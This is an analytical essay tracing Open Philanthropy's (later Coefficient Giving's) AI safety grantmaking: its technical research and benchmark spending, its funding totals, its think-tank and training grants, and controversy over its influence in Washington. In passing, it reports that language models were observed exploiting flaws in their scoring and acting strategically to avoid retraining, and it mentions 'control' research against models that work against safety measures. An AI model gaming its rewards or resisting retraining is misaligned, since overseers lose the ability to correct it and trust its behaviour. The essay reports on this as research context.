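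This changed largely because a highly regarded machine-learning researcher reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction" and praised it. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its advisers' views, taken together, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought there was a fair chance that research so unlike everyone else's would prove extremely valuable. It was also less worried about appearances because it had by then made several other AI grants.

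Karnofsky reported that the other two grants went to Berkeley AI Research and to Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford. With the support for Stuart Russell's and Yoshua Bengio's groups, they formed a programme of mostly academic research into systems that did not yet exist. Berger and Oehlsen explain that, because so few obvious projects were available, Open Philanthropy gave researchers a lot of freedom and knowingly funded people who disagreed with one another.

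Large language models let researchers study safety problems by experiment. In 2017 a researcher could argue that a capable system might hide its aims to avoid correction, but had no such system to examine. By 2025, experimenters had seen models exploit flaws in how they were scored and behave strategically to avoid retraining. Researchers could now provoke the behaviour, try a remedy and measure the result. Liang's group is one example of the change. With Open Philanthropy's support, it later built Cybench, a set of tests that developers and government institutes use to check models for dangerous hacking ability before release.

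Cybench is part of a wider effort to fund benchmarks (standard tests) for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Berger (2025) reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the technical team had spent roughly $25 million on these benchmarks, about half of its 2024 budget of roughly $50 million. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them.

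That is a lopsided portfolio for a funder worried about loss of control. A test can show that a model is dangerous but doesn't make it safer, and Berger noted that rapid progress regularly made new benchmarks obsolete soon after release. Berger and Oehlsen argued that developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have built it, so governments and companies need tests to know which precautions to require. But they also wrote that safeguards were needed "to actually mitigate those risks". Their argument for funding tests is strongest if spending on safeguards follows.

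Spending on technical safety research did follow shorter timelines to some extent. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals for at least $40 million of technical work. According to its programme page, the request covered 21 research areas and was open to proposals ranging from small sums for access to commercial models to the founding of new organisations. Technical giving for the year reached $157 million across more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each.

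The grants of 2026 are much larger. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, which is more than it gave to all technical research the year before. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, partly for work on "control", which tries to keep safety measures effective even when a model is actively working against them. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, start an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. That last grant resembles the 2017 MIRI grant more than it resembles a grant for a benchmark. But Coefficient Giving now decides on grants very differently. It approved this one 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator.

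### What the spending figures count

Coefficient Giving has published comparable totals for 2024 onwards. The 2017 figures give a rough starting point.

| Year | AI grants | Technical safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $40 million, including $30 million for OpenAI | $6.5 million in three grants |
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | no separate total |

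The 2017 total includes strategy and policy, whereas Coefficient Giving describes the later totals as covering technical safety, security and field building. All the totals are commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. This matters most for 2026, when Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. But a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will last three years.

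Adding up the public grants database gives a different total, partly because the database generally leaves out money that other donors give on the organisation's advice. Berger explained that listing this money would mean taking undue credit for it and confusing it with Good Ventures' own grants. These donors supplied about 15 per cent of the funds across all causes in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025. Many AI grants are also listed under other headings, because a separate programme for building capacity against global catastrophic risks pays for courses, career advice and research training. In 2025 the AI programme's page listed more than 320 grants totalling over $450 million, which a reader could easily mistake for everything Open Philanthropy had spent on the subject.

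Independent counts have the same problem. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025. It added up public grants from two of the organisation's funds and said that the total of the unpublished ones was unknown. Its figure is about $50 million higher than Coefficient Giving's own, probably because the two define the field differently.

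### Why Berger called the spending too slow

By one crude measure, spending on technical safety research kept up with the shorter timelines. If the chance of transformative AI by 2036 rises from 10 to 35 per cent, work that is useful only in that case becomes three and a half times as valuable. Technical funding in 2024 was about seven times its 2017 level, excluding funding for OpenAI. Yet Berger wrote that the 2024 rate was "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy was "playing catchup".

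The measure fails because the amount of useful research a dollar buys changes from year to year. Berger said the delay occurred because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior people and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. He did not cite a belief that AI was far off. Open Philanthropy was then too slow to notice that better models were making such research more productive. Cotra's position supports this account. She managed the technical grants until 2024 and had published some of the organisation's shortest timelines two years earlier.

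Some of the slowness was deliberate at first. In his plans for 2018, Karnofsky expected total giving to stay near its existing level for perhaps several years. He tentatively expected to eventually recommend large sums for work on the long-term future, but thought it offered fewer projects ready for funding than causes with quicker results. This judgement was reasonable in 2018, when safety researchers had few capable systems to study.

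It became harder to defend once those systems existed. Hiring was a constraint, but Open Philanthropy had some choice in how to respond. It looked for a senior outsider with long technical experience, failed to find one, and in late 2024 gave the job to Peter Favaloro. Technical giving more than tripled in his first full year. Other things changed that year, including a quicker approval process, but the increase suggests that waiting for the ideal candidate had held back grantmaking. Berger admitted a similar failure over information security, such as protecting AI models from theft. Open Philanthropy had recognised early that this mattered, but for several years nobody there was clearly responsible for it.

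Even after the admission, the organisation underestimated how fast its AI funding would grow. In March 2026 Berger warned that this funding might not increase dramatically that year, because he preferred to build organisations that could use more money later. Within about six months, Coefficient Giving expected to nearly triple its AI funding.

### Whether AI safety is still neglected

Beckstead's 2017 case for funding work on AI risk depended partly on how little others were spending. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) still called the field underfunded. It estimated that donors gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. It also claimed that Open Philanthropy could usually offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would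 make. Good Ventures had decided against some promising work, and some policy groups needed backers whose politics or nationality suited their audience. The essay was an appeal for donors, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason to stress the shortage, but the gap with climate funding is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

New donors have since narrowed the gap between AI safety funding and climate philanthropy. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from almost three quarters to a little over half because other funders' projected giving grows about fivefold. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, accounts for $350 million of the 2026 total and the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million. These projections are rough, and they count some money twice when one funder gives to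 another. If they are roughly right, climate philanthropy at its 2023 level is five to eight times the 2026 total for AI safety.

Spending may grow much further. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the stock-market listings Anthropic and OpenAI were then planning could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $40 billion annually across all causes, not just AI.

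So Beckstead's claim no longer holds in its original form, at least for money in general. Money unconnected to the AI companies may stay scarce, since much of the new wealth is shares in the firms that safety researchers study. Small new projects may also struggle to find funding. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, is starting a fund for early-stage AI work because it thinks that part of the field needs many more funders. Coefficient Giving now has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it says its own staff's time is the main limit on how much it can do.

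## People and institutions for AI strategy and policy

When Wiblin asked which problems Open Philanthropy most struggled to find people for, Beckstead named AI strategy first. Effective altruists had mostly discussed the technical side of AI risk, and few were working on the plan he wanted, which companies and states could all accept. In 2017 strategy and policy shared about $3.5 million with the smaller parts of the AI programme, but in January 2019 a single policy grant was worth $55 million.

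### Whom Beckstead wanted, and what Dewey didn't know

Above all, Beckstead asked for more effective altruists to work on such problems full time. He had read biographies of people who achieved a great deal and concluded that hardly anyone does so through a side project. He wanted less emphasis on "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate).

Beckstead recommended that technically minded people train in machine learning, either through a doctorate or through Google Brain's residency, which he thought was quicker. He could not name a degree for strategy work. He thought strategists needed good judgement and an interest in how institutions and politics work, but didn't need to be quantitative. He suggested that people suited to strategy try some of the open questions 80,000 Hours had published, then talk to Luke Muehlhauser, the colleague who was looking for strategists.

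Beckstead also wanted more people in US government jobs, though he didn't know which parts of the government mattered most. He offered as a model Jason Matheny, who had risen to direct IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He said listeners should try to "reverse engineer" Matheny's career, and that somebody still needed to think through how to do it.

When Wiblin asked whether effective altruism should become a mass movement, Beckstead said it should not in 2017, but left the option open for later. He argued that a mass movement needs standard work to give its members. Teach for America could place large numbers of graduates in classrooms, but AI strategy had no such role, and he doubted that the field needed 2,000 people.

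Dewey also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". Unlike technical safety research, AI strategy did not fit naturally into any academic discipline, because none combined geopolitics, the history of technology policy and a working knowledge of AI. Open Philanthropy was funding the Future of Humanity Institute, talking to think tanks, companies and officials, and making a few experimental grants to see who would be productive.

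### Grants to think tanks

The $55 million went to Georgetown University over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank led by Matheny, whom Beckstead had told people to imitate. CSET would advise the American government, at first mainly on AI and security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* adopted an argument by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that national-security officials pay too much attention to technological superiority. A country can be ahead in AI and still suffer an accident, or enter an arms race in which each side is tempted to strike first. CSET was to follow AI development abroad, write briefings with practical options, and train people for policy jobs. Its founding staff included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who later joined OpenAI's board.

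Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It added $8 million in January 2021, while he was still in charge. He went to the Biden White House later that year, and in August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million, so it evidently thought the centre worth funding without him.

Matheny later became president of RAND, a long-established policy research organisation, and Open Philanthropy then made gifts to RAND that he could spend at his discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, he used the first to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a larger gift six months later, which also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. Good Ventures lists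 a further gift in 2024 and another in its 2025 entry. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million more, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

Altogether, Open Philanthropy committed at least $90 million from its AI programme to institutions that Matheny was leading at the time. Dewey had not known where to find strategists, and for several years Open Philanthropy relied largely on Matheny, an experienced official, to hire them.

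Two smaller organisations specialise in AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Yale in 2016. Open Philanthropy lists grants to it totalling about $13 million by February 2025, the first of them $450,000 in 2020. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* adds $2.8 million for research and for preparing newcomers to the field. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy studies standards, international governance and "compute governance", which uses control over advanced chips to influence who can build powerful AI. It received two grants in 2024 (Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)*). A two-year grant, Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, raised its annual support by about half.

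| Institution | AI grants with a published amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million (2019); $8 million and $38.9 million (2021) | Analysis and advice for policymakers on security and new technologies |
| RAND | $5.5 million and $10.5 million (2023); $2.5 million (2024); $2.5 million (2025); $6 million (after July 2024) | Policy training, a research fund, China studies, the graduate school, the technology and security centre |
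| GovAI | about $13 million (2020 to February 2025); $2.8 million (June 2025) | Research on AI governance and a talent pipeline |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $3 million and $0.8 million (2024); $11.5 million (2025) | Salaries and running costs, then general support |

Most of this money paid for capacity, and the grantees chose the research questions. Open Philanthropy came closer to asking for Beckstead's missing plan when it later sought proposals on AI governance. It invited work on government policies detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out, and on practices that the leading AI companies could adopt.

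### Training, and what placement rates can show

Dewey called the doctoral fellowship planned for autumn 2017 an experiment. Until then, Open Philanthropy had mostly supported students through grants to their professors, but he expected much of the best research to come from students who learned about the alignment problem early.

Later programmes supported people at more career stages, and several focused on policy. Muehlhauser investigated a round of scholarships for people exploring careers in AI policy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support*. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, or MATS, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors in technical safety and governance. BlueDot Impact runs online courses. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year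 government placements, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023).

In a 2025 essay appealing for more donors, Open Philanthropy wrote that BlueDot had trained more than 4,500 people, some of whom now work at the United Nations, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the main AI companies. The essay also describes the 4,500 as "enrolled", so the figure may include people who did not finish the training. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, including jobs at AI companies.

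Neither number measures the difference the funding made. People apply to MATS because they already want to work on AI safety, and MATS picks the most promising of them. If 60 of every 100 participants would have found such work anyway, the programme would have added 20 people to the field instead of 80, at four times the cost per person that the placement rate implies. If employers have a fixed number of posts, some of those 20 may have displaced other candidates. A better test would be to track the applicants MATS narrowly rejected and count how many entered the field without it.

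BlueDot alone has taught more than twice as many people as the 2,000 Beckstead thought unnecessary, but its short courses are not the full-time specialism he wanted. The shortage has also shifted towards people who can start projects and people who can evaluate them for funding. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from Coefficient Giving, reports that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support, including policy work in important countries that nobody has covered. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to give tens of billions of dollars, with very few people able to identify and vet projects for them. Both are recruitment notices, so their writers had reason to stress the need, but they fit Beckstead's argument that a field needs people who can create roles before it can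 absorb large numbers of recruits.

### From doubts about regulation to support for some of it

In 2016 Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive at that time. The systems then in use were very beneficial and posed few risks, so slowing them would do more harm than good, and strict rules might drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that his own grantees, being paid to discuss the misuse of AI, would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which could lead to bad laws. He still wanted institutions that could judge when regulation made sense, even if they advised against it for the foreseeable future.

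When Open Philanthropy made the CSET grant, it still worried that the new centre might provoke premature regulation. It listed this possibility among its reservations and relied on CSET's staff to communicate carefully.

By 2020 Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter rules in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards, as he wrote in a passage that Berger and Oehlsen quote. He was equally unsure whether faster AI development would help by making countries richer and more cooperative, or hurt by leaving less time to prepare.

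Five years later Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments had "a crucial role to play" and could already use many policy tools. The work they valued included proposals to require large developers to adopt safety and security practices, such as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill, and California's SB 53, whose sponsors included the project Beckstead had co-founded. They noted that Open Philanthropy had funded only some of the work they listed, so the mention of SB 53 shows approval but does not establish that the foundation paid for the campaign.

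Karnofsky's 2016 premise that existing systems posed few risks no longer held. OpenAI and Anthropic said in February 2025 that their models were nearing the ability to help someone design a biological weapon, and GPT-5 later crossed OpenAI's internal threshold for "high" risk in biology and chemistry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly ranked catastrophic AI risk with nuclear war. Researchers had also seen models misbehave in ways that were mostly theoretical in 2016.

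Policymakers also had better tools. Several AI companies, the testing organisation METR, a British government department and the Carnegie Endowment had helped develop "if-then" policies, under which a developer must add specified safeguards if its model reaches a specified level of danger. Such a rule requires little of developers while their models are harmless, which partly addresses Karnofsky's fear of regulating too early. It is also the closest thing in this record to Beckstead's idea of a plan that both companies and states could accept, although they could share this format and still disagree about where to set each threshold.

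Karnofsky's fear of driving research abroad persisted. Berger and Oehlsen thought it very important that democracies keep their lead over authoritarian countries, and they remained sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. Their support for regulating the most dangerous systems of 2025 was far from a complete reversal of his objection to regulating the AI of 2016.

### The argument about influence in Washington

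By 2023, people Open Philanthropy had helped train were working in Congress, and critics objected. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the foundation, through Horizon, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators who led work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Fortune (2023) relayed the story and described the influence as wielded "covertly".

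Among the critics, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that focusing on speculative disasters would draw attention away from existing harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also feared that funded experts would promote licences for advanced AI that only the leading companies could afford. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was paying.

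Personal and financial ties made the complaints more serious. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Matheny had just joined the trust that helps govern it. Moskovitz answered that any returns would go to philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that anyone involved was motivated by money. Levine added that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. He and Raji could both be right, because a licence requirement would not affect a start-up with no plans to build such a model but would seriously hinder one that wants to challenge OpenAI. Among the companies, Altman had called for licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked like "picking winners".

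Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals, did not steer fellows to particular offices and did not select for belief in long-term risks. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. RAND and CSET said funders had no control over their conclusions.

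"Covertly" was too strong, since Horizon named its fellows and their placements on its website. But Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Skaggs's request for disclosure was reasonable whatever the fellows believed. The charge of undue influence is harder to settle. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on his licensing plan, and other offices said that senior staff supervised theirs. Matheny claimed more influence for RAND, telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The critics in Politico's article would take that as proof of their case, though a funder hoping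 to improve policy would consider it a success.

By 2026 the right was attacking the effective altruism movement as well. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described how the Trump administration criticized the movement for promoting AI "doom", which its opponents called a distraction from public concern. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a version of the 2023 complaint with Anthropic's allies as the donors. Bipartisan support, which Berger and Oehlsen had made one of their principles, was becoming harder to keep.

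### Why Open Philanthropy wanted other funders

An Open Philanthropy newsletter (2025) credits the 2025 appeal for more donors to Berger and Liz Givens, who conceded part of the critics' point. They argued that in policy work, the source of a grant affects how much people trust the recipient. A conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy from European ones. Some conservative groups might do useful work on AI but not suit Good Ventures at all.

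Many of the best grantees also wanted Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budgets. If a group limits one funder to a share *c* of its income and everyone else gives *O*, that funder can give at most *cO*/(1 − *c*). For each dollar from other donors, Good Ventures could therefore give up to a dollar under a limit of one half, or 50 cents under a limit of one third. Open Philanthropy sometimes offered formal matching grants as well.

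Smaller amounts had long been available from other funders. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity in 2019, but four years later Politico still described the centre as almost entirely dependent on Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about $1 million to RAND's technology centre in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists $756,000 from him for GovAI. Open Philanthropy's listed grants to GovAI that year came to more than $6 million.

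New donors would make grantees less dependent on Good Ventures' money, but not necessarily on Open Philanthropy's judgement. Open Philanthropy's partnerships team was advising more than 20 donors on AI safety. If they all follow the same advice, a think tank with many funders could still depend on one small group of grantmakers for its budget. The essay also welcomed funds that choose grants independently, which address the criticism better.

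### Was concentration of power neglected?

Beckstead wanted a plan that addressed both of the AI risks he described, but the stated purposes of the grants to CSET, RAND, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy don't mention concentration of power. These short descriptions are weak evidence that the grants neglected it, because general support lets researchers choose their topics, and work on chips or international agreements could be relevant to both risks. The reasoning behind the CSET grant also covered arms races.

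When the organisation did write about power, it was mostly concerned with foreign governments. Berger and Oehlsen listed authoritarian control, through surveillance and personalised propaganda, among the outcomes that worried them most. RAND's China centre and the work on protecting AI models from theft fit that concern. This work helps democracies and the companies based in them stay ahead, but it does little to prevent one of those companies, or an elected government, from misusing its lead. Beckstead's description had covered any group with an advantage, but Raji, a critic of the grants, was the one who pressed the worry about American companies.
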